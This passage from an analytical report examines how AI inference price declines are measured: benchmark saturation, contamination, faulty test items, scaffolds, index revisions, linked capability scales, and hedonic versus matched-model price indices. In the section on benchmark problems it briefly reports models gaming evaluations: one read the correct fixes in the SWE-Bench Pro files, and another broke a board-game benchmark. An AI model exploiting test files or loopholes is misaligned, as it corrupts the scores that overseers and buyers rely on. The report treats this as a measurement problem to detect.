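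The final table compares pairs of estimates and gives the likely contribution of each difference in method. It leaves out Zhu's index, which averages over the market instead of following the lowest price. The numbers in brackets are annual factors.

| Estimates compared | Unit | Period | Threshold | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller (10) and Epoch AI, 2025 (median 50) | Little effect: both price tokens | Some effect: Appenzeller's main series starts in 2021, most of Epoch AI's in 2023 or later | Main cause: Epoch AI includes many newly reached scores | Some effect: Epoch AI covers more companies |
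| Epoch AI, 2025 (median 50) and Gundlach and colleagues (5–12) | Some effect: the MIT costs include the growth in reasoning tokens | Unclear: Epoch AI's own rates are higher from 2024 | Large effect: the MIT regression fits one rate to all scores | Large effect: Epoch AI's series have only four to nine prices |
| Gundlach and colleagues (5–12) and Roodman (13) | Little effect: both price benchmark runs | Unclear: Roodman's data start earlier and end later | Some effect: Roodman follows the cheapest route to each score | Some effect: Roodman includes games and more effort settings |
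| Roodman (13) and the 725-fold example (81) | No effect | Large effect: the example probably ends on the day of a price cut | Large effect: one score, close to the record at the start | Large effect: two models, one of uncertain identity |
| Roodman (13) and WeirdML (65) | Little effect: both include the tokens used | Some effect: WeirdML's data end in 2025 and use that year's prices throughout | Large effect: every series starts when a model first reached the score | Some effect: coding tasks only, and the type of regression matters |

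## When the benchmark changes underneath the curve

A price curve at fixed capability is accurate only if a given score means the same thing at every date. If an expensive model scored 75% in 2025 and a cheap one scores 75% in 2026, they count as equally capable on the curve. But the cheap model's training data may have included the questions, or its developer may have tuned it for that kind of test. The test may also have changed. Most of these problems make prices seem to fall faster than they did, though some have the opposite effect.

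### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. In 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped two saturated tests from its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. It removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June and GPQA Diamond, the basis of many published price curves, in September.

If the threshold is close to the maximum score, a weak model and a strong one can both pass it with nearly the same score. The weak model is usually cheaper, so its price is the one recorded, and the decline looks faster than it is. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error of a score is 3.5 percentage points at 50% and only 1.5 at 95%, which makes high scores look more precise. But on the logit scale, which better reflects differences in ability, the standard error more than doubles, from 0.14 to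 0.32.

A lower threshold avoids this problem but tracks a level of performance that is becoming outdated. The price of reaching an old score falls more slowly than the price of reaching a new one, so a study that keeps using a saturated test will tend to find a slowdown, even if the newest capabilities are getting cheaper as fast as before.

Running the models near the threshold on a harder test shows whether they really are similar. For its indices of ability in particular subjects, Epoch AI requires a model to have scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the subject. Another remedy is to remove the easy questions. For CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. This separates the best models again, but scores on the remaining 40 problems can't be compared with earlier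 scores.

### Leaked questions and models tuned to the test

Contamination means a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. It raises the score without making the model better at new problems. Newer models have had more chances to train on an old test, so contamination usually exaggerates the price decline, and the bias can grow as the test ages. A new test may not solve the problem, because 38% of benchmarks reuse existing tests or exams, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*.

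Outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so they need indirect evidence. A model that does much better on a test's public questions than on equally difficult private ones has probably trained on the public ones. Epoch AI blocks bots from its published logs of test runs to keep the questions out of training data. Answers can also leak during the test, as when GPT-5.6 Sol read the correct fixes in the SWE-Bench Pro files. The next section covers Zhu's audit of contamination and its effect on a price index.

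A developer can also train a model on the kind of task a popular benchmark contains, without using its actual questions. The resulting score is accurate for that benchmark but overstates the model's wider ability. Price curves are especially prone to this error because they track the cheapest model above the threshold. Among dozens of small, cheap models, that model is likely to have an unusually high score for its general ability.

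Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune for benchmarks more aggressively than others do. In August 2026, Willison noted that a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, equal to GPT-5.6 Luna and one point below a 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model. Willison called the small model "truly astonishing", but the score alone can't show whether it reflects the model's general ability or tuning for benchmarks.

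The latest major version of the index, released in October 2026, gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, up from 45% in the previous version. Artificial Analysis found that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. Contamination may explain some of this, but harder or less familiar tasks must explain at least part of it, because the gap was widest on two tests that aren't private, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science.

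Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of those open-weight models, scored highest of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. It scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Both tests require a model to work through a command line, but the second consists of scientific research tasks. Kimi may have been tuned for the first test, or it may be weaker at science. Either way, a price curve based on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would treat it as a substitute for models that are much better at Terminal-Bench-Science.

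Cheap models can vary just as much on everyday work. Fronset's *Price per Task Doesn't Predict LLM Quality or Real Cost* ranks Claude Haiku 5.5 fifth of 30 at checking research queries but 35th of 40 at writing them. Fronset sells a service for choosing between models.

### Faulty questions

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected set, released on 12 June after a human review. The update addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the benchmark. Scores from before and after the update belong in separate price curves.

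Suppose a tenth of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, and a model solves 80% of the sound questions and never matches a wrong key. It scores 72% on the original test and 80% without the faulty questions. If a price curve with a 75% threshold uses old scores for old models and corrected scores for new ones, the new models gain points from the correction alone, and the price appears to fall faster than it really did. Using the faulty version throughout avoids this bias but limits a model to 90% unless it reproduces the errors. A score well above that limit would suggest that the model had trained on the answer key.

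Correcting a benchmark can also change how models rank. The Stanford AI Lab found that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second place on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after the faulty questions were revised. A price curve depends on which models pass the threshold, so subtracting the same number of points from every score wouldn't correct for such errors.

Faulty coding tests can reject correct solutions. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly for this reason, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) agrees that many of the old tasks are broken but says the replacement is worse.

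In October 2026, Epoch AI started Benchmark Reviews, an auditing programme that classes benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Stewart also mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a way to break Epoch AI's own board-game benchmark. Reading a sample of high-scoring runs can reveal such exploits.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

The software around a model can matter more than several months of progress in the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to play unfamiliar puzzle games without being told the rules. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results from the test's organiser quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz,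 2026).

The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a similar gap in September. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports 99.9% with OpenAI's scaffold and 62.7% with the organiser's. A researcher who took the lower score for September and the higher one for November would see a gain of 37 points, although the gain on the standard setup was less than 8.

The difference comes largely from what a model can remember between moves. The standard scaffold lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a run of GPT-6 Astra on that setup cost $26,000. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning available and condensed the record when it grew too long. With these two settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading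 model had got past the first level with the official scaffold.

Both setups can support a valid price curve. The adapted one is closer to what customers get if they use OpenAI's own tools, while the standard one is better for comparing models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* makes the same distinction for coding tests. It reports that changing the scaffold alone shifts scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

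Taking each model's best published result exaggerates how much cheaper the models themselves have become, because scaffolds improve too. Using one old scaffold throughout can understate it, since the scaffold may prevent newer models from using their full abilities. A researcher can measure the scaffold's effect by running one old and one new model on both scaffolds. If the new scaffold raises the new model's score much more than the old model's, adding a fixed number of points to the old-scaffold results won't make them comparable with the new ones.

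Even on a multiple-choice test, a model's score can depend on the settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the configuration. The 725-fold price decline discussed in the previous section was calculated using a threshold of 75%, so the settings could determine whether a model like that one qualified.

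### When an index changes its contents

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in 2026. Some made only small changes. An August update to the grading models and one test moved most scores by less than a point, though Artificial Analysis found that one Meta model gained 2.7. Others changed the scale completely. VentureBeat reported that the top score fell from 73 to no more than 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3.

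The table shows how several models' scores changed over the summer of 2026. The first column comes from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, a copy of the rankings from 7 June, and the others come from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Version 4.0, early June | Version 4.1, June–July | Version 4.3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | – |
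| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 51 | 38 |

The models' scores fell by different amounts, so no fixed adjustment can convert scores from one version to another. In June, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open-weight model from Xiaomi, lost 12. By September, MiMo had lost more than half its original score.

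Joining the benchmark versions at a fixed threshold can make a fall in price look like a large increase. In July, Artificial Analysis listed Luna as the cheapest model that scored at least 50, at $0.21 per task. In September, Luna scored only 38. The lowest cost that Artificial Analysis quoted for a score above 50 was then $3.26, for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. Even if a lower setting reached 50 for somewhat less, the joined curve would show a steep rise within about two months.

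The tasks changed as well as the scores, which makes the costs hard to compare. OpenAI cut Luna's token prices by 80% at the end of July, so the old tasks should have cost about 4 cents each in September. But Luna's reported cost was 18 cents per task, which suggests that the average task in the new version used roughly four times as many tokens. The version change therefore hid most of the price cut.

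Older models also don't get scores on a new version right away. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of model designs, found version 5.0 scores for only 15 of 87 matching models in early November, and keeps these separate from the version 4.3.2 scores. Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of AI trends, stopped using the index because only the newest models had been re-scored under version 5.

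### Linking one benchmark to another

Exam boards often face the same problem. The blogger datamager, who built a long-running AI index, points to the SAT, an American entrance exam whose questions change every year while its scores stay comparable. Examiners can link two versions of an exam by including some of the same questions in both. AI researchers usually link two benchmarks through models that have been tested on both.

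Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability scale that covers many benchmarks. They estimate three kinds of quantity: the capability C of each model, and the difficulty D and slope α of each benchmark. The equation is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ is the inverse of the logit. A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. The slope describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. If C exceeds D by 1, the expected score is 73% with a slope of 1 and 95% with a slope of 3. A steep benchmark distinguishes well between models close to its difficulty but saturates quickly.

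The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The data can't determine the scale's zero or its unit, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

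### A small example

Suppose a new benchmark replaces an old one. Models P, Q and R have scores on both, S has a score only on the old one, and T has a score only on the new one.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 9% |
| Q | 80% | 30% |
| R | 90% | 60% |
| S | 85% | – |
| T | – | 45% |

1. Give the old test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The capability of each model that took it is then the logit of its old score: 0.41 for P, 1.39 for Q, 2.20 for R and 1.73 for S.
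2. Take the logits of the new scores of P, Q and R, which are −2.31, −0.85 and 0.41, and fit a straight line to them against capability. The line has a slope of 1.52 and crosses zero at 1.94, which are the new test's slope and difficulty.
3. Convert T's score. The logit of 45% is −0.20, so its capability is 1.94 − 0.20 / 1.52, or 1.80. That is equivalent to 86% on the old test.

T is therefore about as capable as S. If a customer's typical job costs 20 cents with S and 2 cents with T, the price of that capability has fallen tenfold. Both costs have to be for the same job, because linking the scores doesn't make the cost of an old question comparable with the cost of a new one.

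Now suppose Q is the only model that has taken both tests. One point can't determine the slope of a line. If the new test's slope is 0.5, T's score is equivalent to 94% on the old test. If the slope is 3, it is equivalent to 83%, so T falls short of S and there is no tenfold price fall.

A second shared model helps little if it is very similar to the first. Suppose it scores 82% on the old test and 35% on the new one. An error of three points either way in the new test score could put the slope anywhere from 0.7 to 2.8. The shared models could be this similar if a new index version covers only the latest leading models. If the tests share no models, the scores can't determine the new test's difficulty. Software may still produce a number, because the fitting method usually includes a small penalty on extreme values, but that number would depend on the penalty rather than on evidence.

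The choice of shared models can also bias the link. If all of them were tuned to the old test, their old scores will overstate their capabilities and make the new test look harder than it is. A cheap model evaluated only on the new test will then be rated too highly, which exaggerates the price decline.

### Using a linked scale for prices

Researchers can track prices for longer with a linked scale than with any one benchmark, but the scale's scores are estimates that can change. Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results, so an old model's score may shift even if its own results stay the same. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, a shift of three points equals more than two months of progress, enough to change which model counts as the first to pass a threshold. A price record should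 therefore include the date the scores were downloaded.

The difficulty of new benchmarks is particularly uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones because few models have done well on them yet. If newer models get too much credit for their results on those tests, the price decline will look too fast. The estimate also depends on how benchmarks are divided, since splitting one into two similar halves doubles its influence even though the questions are the same.

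A model's cost and score have to come from the same effort setting. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, explains that the Epoch index takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across effort settings and hosts. Combining that score with the cost of a low-effort run would make the model look far cheaper than it is. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, for example, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 per task and 58 at maximum effort for $10.04.

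A single capability score also can't describe every ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If a cheap model sets the price on a benchmark where it greatly exceeds its predicted score, the curve probably reflects a specialised skill or tuning.

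Artificial Analysis introduced its own linked scale, the Progress Index, in October 2026. The price curves in its *AI Trends* now use thresholds on that scale instead of the changing Intelligence Index. But the costs are still per Intelligence Index task, so they are comparable over time only if all the models ran the same version of those tasks.

### Checks on a price curve

The most direct check is to plot the curve again using a newer benchmark, preferably one with private questions. If the price falls 20-fold a year on an old public test but only 8-fold on a private one, leaked questions or tuning to the test may explain the difference. Both curves should start the same length of time after a model first reached the threshold on that test. Otherwise, the newer test could show a faster decline even if the old one is contaminated.

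A study that combines several benchmarks should also recalculate its result with each one left out. Epoch AI's average price decline of 13-fold a year would be larger without the games, where prices fell more slowly than in mathematics. A study that uses a linked scale has to refit every model's capability score without the omitted benchmark, because that benchmark's results affect all the scores.

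Replacing the entire scale is a stricter test. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimated how quickly demand for an existing model erodes as better ones appear, using its own capability measure and then Epoch AI's. The two measures had a correlation of 0.95 and gave similar rates, 2.27 and 2.34 log points a year. The full sample, which included models that Epoch AI doesn't cover, gave 2.78. The choice of models therefore mattered more here than the choice of scale, so researchers should compare two scales on the same models.

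The small model that sets the latest price should be tested against the larger model that first reached the threshold, using the same tools and the same new tasks from outside the benchmark. Ideally, these tasks are real work from the buyer. If each model succeeds on about three quarters of 100 tasks, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 12 points, so a trial this small can detect only a large gap in ability. If the small model does clearly worse, the curve shows the falling price of passing the benchmark, not of doing the larger model's work.

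Researchers should join two versions of an index into one curve only if enough models, with a wide range of scores, have results on both. They can use these shared models to estimate how scores on the two versions correspond, and check how much the price trend changes when each model is left out. Otherwise, the old curve should end with the old version, and the new version should start a separate curve with its own threshold and costs.

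## Building a price index for the whole market

A price curve at fixed capability tracks one cheap model at a time. That suits a buyer who needs a certain score, but a statistician has to convert everything that businesses and households spend on AI into a quantity. If spending on inference doubles in a year, buyers may be getting twice as much or far more, depending on what happened to prices. Statisticians calculate the quantity by dividing spending by a price index, which is called a deflator when used this way. The deflator has to cover models across the full range of capability and price.

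Zhu found that prices fell at a rate of 7% using a matched-model index and 40% using a hedonic index, for the same market over the same months. If spending doubles, a 7% fall in the index implies that quantity grows by a factor of about 2.15, while a 40% fall implies a factor of 3.3.

### Following the same products

A matched-model index compares each product's price with the price of the same product a month earlier. The simplest version, the Jevons index, takes the geometric mean of these ratios:

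monthly change = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n), where r is this month's price divided by last month's

Multiplying the monthly changes together, which is called chaining, gives a longer series. A new model has no price for the previous month, so it enters the comparison only in its second month. If it offered more for the same money at launch, the index never records that gain.

This method works well enough if better products force sellers to cut the prices of old ones. In a Federal Reserve note, *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain that shops used to discount the old version of packaged software when a new one came out, and that the discount reflected the value of the new features. AI companies rarely cut an old model's price. Zhu points to a precedent in microprocessors, where the official matched-model index understated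 the price decline once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips.

Matching products over a long period also leaves out most of the market. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, counts 22 language models on sale in January 2024 and 453 in April 2026. Even if all 22 were still on sale, they would make up only about 5% of the April 2026 total. Monthly chaining covers more models, but Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* that small errors can build up over many months.

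A matched-model index records a price cut to an existing model, such as the 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna. But if the index weights 250 listings equally, that cut lowers it by only 0.6%.

### Holding capability constant

A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate what a given level of capability costs each month:

log price = constant + gradient × capability + month effect + error

The gradient measures how much more a buyer pays for a more capable model in the same month. The month effect measures how far prices have moved since the first month, after adjusting for capability. Changes in this effect are the changes in the index. A new model counts from its first month because the regression uses only its price and capability.

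Here is a market with two models in the first month and three in the second.

| Capability | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | $20 | $20 |
| 3 | – | $20 |

The matched-model index shows no change, since both old models cost the same as before. The hedonic index uses the gradient of log price from month one, when an extra unit of capability doubles the price, so the gradient is ln 2, or 0.693. At that gradient, a model with a capability of 3 should cost $40. The new model costs half that, which puts it 0.693 below the line in logs, while the two old models are still on the line. The average of the three gaps is −0.231, so the hedonic index falls by 21%.

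The same figure comes from splitting the change into two parts. The average log price rises by 0.116, because the new model costs more than the old average. Average capability rises from 1.5 to 2, which would raise the log price by 0.347 at a gradient of 0.693. Subtracting 0.347 from 0.116 gives −0.231.

A price curve for a capability of 2 would show no change here, because the cheapest such model costs $20 in both months. The hedonic index falls only because the regression estimates a month-one price of $40 for a model that nobody sold. Such extrapolation is less of a problem when the models on sale in consecutive months cover nearly the same range of capability. In Zhu's data, the overlap was never less than about 90%.

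The result also depends heavily on the gradient, which the example holds at its month-one value. If the regression instead fits one gradient to all five prices, the cheap new model lowers the gradient to 0.416 and the index falls by only 9%. Zhu therefore lets the gradient change over time. The regression runs on 13 months of data at a time, and each run contributes only its last monthly change to the index. The gradient fell by nearly half between the first run and the last.

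A hedonic index can fall more slowly than a matched-model one. For clothes that Amazon sold between 2013 and 2017, Bajari and colleagues found a decline of 3.1% a year with a matched-model index and 1.0% with a hedonic one. They attribute the gap to errors from frequent chaining and to the matched-model index's lack of quality adjustment. Shops also tend to mark down clothes as they go out of season, which a matched-model index would record as falling prices even if next season's clothes cost the same as before. AI follows the opposite pattern, in which old products keep steady prices and new ones offer better value.

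### The estimate for AI inference

Zhu combined the 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks. The scale covers 782 models, and 500 of them also have prices. Each price is a weighted average of the model's input and output prices, assuming three input tokens for every output token.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell by 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), or 0.51 in logs. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs, so the whole decline came from better models. Average capability rose by nearly one and a half standard deviations over the 18 months, which, by the regression's estimate, is equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year in logs.

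Most of the decline came in a few steps, when new models entered the data. The table shows the three largest steps, with each model's estimated share of the step.

| Month | Change in log index | Main new models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | DeepSeek-R1 (34%), o3-mini (13%) |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | GPT-4.1 nano (66%), GPT-4.1 mini (33%) |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | GPT-5 nano (43%), GPT-5 mini (21%) |

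Models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.002 in any of these months. February and September together account for half of the total decline, so the annual rate depends on whether the period includes them. Starting the index one month later, which leaves out the February step, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

The index fell by 0.81 between January and December 2025, then rose by 0.05 in the first seven months of 2026, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. At its average rate of decline of 0.51 a year, the index would have fallen by 0.30 in those seven months, so the decline clearly slowed. The data are still compatible with a fall of up to about 28% a year.

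Other evidence, such as CatalystNeuro's estimate of a 30-fold fall in cost per task in the year to August 2026, suggests that prices were still dropping fast. Both findings could be right, because one very cheap model is enough to lower the price of reaching a given score but hardly moves an average over hundreds of listings.

But averaging doesn't fully explain why Zhu's rate is so far below Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold annual fall. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability. That price fell 1.6-fold a year for the median level of January 2025 and 2.3-fold for the level that marked the top quarter of models. The second estimate ranges from 1.2-fold to 4.3-fold once uncertainty about the models' capability is included. About 14 models already exceeded the lower level at the start and about seven exceeded the higher one, so the steepest part of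 the decline had probably passed, whereas Roodman's average includes scores that models had only just reached.

Zhu's index of the price per completed task does not establish that the price fell. Its three versions gave a rise of 0.31 a year, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, and all their intervals included zero. Each version covers a different set of months, but all three use the same token counts from summer 2026. The data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

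A reliable index of the price per task may become more important if AI companies stop charging by the token. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay only for completed work. An index of token prices would leave out sales made that way.

### How the capability scale affects the rate

The hedonic index uses a capability estimate for every model, and these estimates contain errors. Zhu handled the errors in three ways. The simplest treats each estimate as exact. The method Zhu chose before running the analysis draws 20 plausible values for each model from within its margin of error, calculates the index with each set and combines the results. The third method, regression calibration, pulls the least certain estimates towards the average for models that entered in the same month.

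Using plausible values makes the index fall more slowly. They are drawn at random without using price, which weakens the measured relationship between price and capability. The gradient falls to about 0.6 of its value with exact estimates, so the same improvement in capability counts for less in the index. The table gives the annual log rates of decline with 95% intervals, where a negative figure means a rise.

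| Treatment of errors | All ten linking benchmarks | Without six flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct for these data. The six central estimates run from 0.34 to 0.89, about five to twelve times the matched-model rate. They are equivalent to annual falls of 29% to 59%.

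The last column of the table comes from an audit of the capability scale. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on the scale, and Zhu tested them for signs of contamination. The planned test compared models released before each benchmark with those released after it, but for seven of the ten, nearly all the models came after the benchmark. A second test checked whether models of the same estimated capability scored differently depending on their release year. Zhu could use it on nine benchmarks, and it flagged six: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, the mathematics test GSM8K, a set of school science questions called ARC, and two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

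Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models of different years, such as new training methods. Removing the six benchmarks doesn't leave a clean scale, because the planned test flagged three of the four that remain: WeirdML, a mock AIME and METR's measure of how long a task models can complete. Those three were the only benchmarks the test could assess.

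Removing the six flagged benchmarks barely changes the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two scales. But it lowers the rate of decline by 0.51 a year with exact estimates, 0.40 with regression calibration, and 0.17 with plausible values, though the 0.17 drop could be due to chance.

The index can change this much while the ranking stays the same because it depends on the distances between the models' capabilities. If better tests showed that the new model's capability in the example above was 2.2 instead of 3, it would still be the best of the three. But the month-one line would predict a price of $23 for it, not $40, and the index would fall by 4.5% instead of 21%. Stretching the whole scale evenly has no effect, since doubling every model's capability halves the gradient. The index changes only if some distances grow or shrink relative to others.

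In Zhu's data, dropping the six flagged benchmarks mainly changed the gradient, which is the price of capability that the regression estimates by comparing models on sale at the same time. With exact estimates, a model one standard deviation more capable cost 2.7 times as much using all ten benchmarks, but only 1.6 times as much without the flagged six. The average gain in capability over the 18 months hardly changed, but each unit of that gain was worth about half as much in logs. If contamination had simply inflated the scores of newer models, the gain itself would probably have shrunk. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that the index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks than that leaked questions exaggerated the decline.

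Agreement with other rankings is also weak support for the index. Zhu's scale has a correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 504 models, but the two scales could space those models differently. In a stricter check using answers to individual questions on five benchmarks, the median correlation with the scale was 0.73. The correlation was only 0.10 on chess puzzles, so a single capability figure barely predicts how well a model solves them.

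The scale is less precise for weaker models. The typical error for the bottom fifth of models is more than twice that for the top fifth, because developers and evaluators test leading models on many more benchmarks.

### A new source that looked like a price fall

The first version of Zhu's study reported a faster decline, 0.73 a year, and concluded that matched-model methods missed 87% of it. Zhu took the prices through July from archived web pages, but those for the final month, August 2026, from live pages, mostly OpenRouter's, which listed many models that the archive had never captured.

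The change of source replaced nearly the whole sample. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 listings were new. The published rates imply that the index fell by about 0.39 in August, far more than in September 2025, which had the largest step in the archived data. Yet 203 models had a price in both months, though not always under the same listing. Their median price change was zero, and nearly three quarters cost exactly the same. August prices included the cut to Luna, but one listing among 242 could account for less than 0.01 of the fall.

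A rule written in advance would have kept August in the data. It checked whether newly observed models caused much of the fall, but it couldn't detect that almost every listing had changed. After seeing the result, Zhu set the rule aside, ended the main series in July and disclosed the decision. The unchanged prices of the 203 models justify choosing the end date after seeing the data, which would normally be suspect, and the revised rate is lower than the original.

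The November 2026 version also withdraws the first version's finding on the price per completed task. Press reports that still give the 87% figure, or a decline in the price per task, rely on the first version.

A similar error could affect any price history that switches from an archive to a live feed. Collecting prices from both sources for a few months shows whether they agree. If they don't, the new source's prices can form a separate series, linked to the old one through the overlapping months.

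### Weights and the OECD's index

Zhu's index weights every listing equally, so a model that nobody uses counts as much as the most popular one. The only check on how this affects the results covers 56 models with records of their use on OpenRouter in 2025. A hedonic index of these models fell 7-fold a year with equal weights and 22-fold with weights based on tokens used. In logs, these annual declines are 1.94 and 3.07, with wide intervals of 1.05 to 2.80 and 1.70 to 4.06. Matched-model indices for the same models rose slightly.

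Even with equal weights, these rates are much higher than the main estimate, partly because they cover only 2025, when prices fell fastest, and come from a simpler regression. The models that customers chose may also have improved more than the rest of the market. If so, an index with equal weights understates how quickly most users' options improved.

Weighting by tokens also introduces a bias, because price statistics normally weight by share of spending. Suppose a model priced at 50 cents per million tokens handles 80% of the tokens and a model priced at $10 handles the rest. The cheaper model gets 80% of the weight by tokens but only 17% by spending. Small, cheap models caused much of the price decline in 2025, so an index weighted by spending would probably fall more slowly than one weighted by tokens.

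The OECD publishes its own quality-adjusted index. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average fall of 80% in two years. Zhu dates that fall to between March 2023 and January 2025, which is an annual decline of 0.88 in logs, or 58%. This index covers image and speech models as well as text. The OECD's 2026 brief reports that the index for language models alone fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 0.72 a year in logs. Both rates are within Zhu's range. The two figures cover different kinds of model, so they don't show that the decline slowed.

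The OECD measures both price and quality differently from Zhu. According to OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on its method, the price of a model is the average across all the companies that host it, with a 75% weight on input. Quality is a weighted average of scores on several tests and ratings from human users. The note also describes an adjustment for hidden reasoning tokens, which should bring the price closer to what a customer pays for an answer:

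price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × reasoning coefficient

The published definition of the coefficient seems to be inverted. The note defines it as visible output tokens divided by all output tokens, which is less than 1 for a reasoning model. For a model priced at $2 for input and $10 for output, with one in five output tokens visible, the coefficient is 0.2. This lowers the model's price from $4 to $2, so the model looks cheaper because it reasons. The OECD presumably intends the inverse ratio, 5, which raises the price to $14.

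Even a correct adjustment of this kind wouldn't capture growth in the number of steps agents take. The OECD brief warns that agents use so many more tokens per task that the effective cost of using AI could rise while its index falls.

### Software in official statistics

American statistical agencies don't publish a price index for AI inference, but they face the same problem with software that includes AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the matched-model method for software in its consumer price index and doesn't adjust for quality. Until recently, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) applied that software index to consumer spending in the national accounts, the source of the inflation measure that the Federal Reserve targets.

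The software index had fallen by about 5% a year for decades, but between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose at an annualised rate of 73%, or about 20% in four months. Annualised core inflation, which excludes food and energy, stood at 4.4%. Barbarino and colleagues calculate that the rise in software prices added two thirds of a percentage point to it, although software makes up only 1.2% of the core basket.

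Part of the rise came from flash drives, which are in the same consumer price category as software and rose in price by about 70% as data centres bought up memory chips. But Barbarino and colleagues suspect that AI features distort the software part too. Software companies now sell subscriptions that they update continuously, so there is no old version for shops to discount. Many also offer AI tools for a flat monthly fee. If customers use those tools more and the company raises the fee to cover the computing cost, the index records a price rise, even though customers are also getting more.

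To estimate the effect, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 117 benchmark results and found an average improvement of 39.4% over the period. They assumed that software improved by a quarter or half as much and reduced software's price rise accordingly. The table shows the annualised price rise for the whole software category after removing flash drives and other blank media. The last column is recalculated from their figures.

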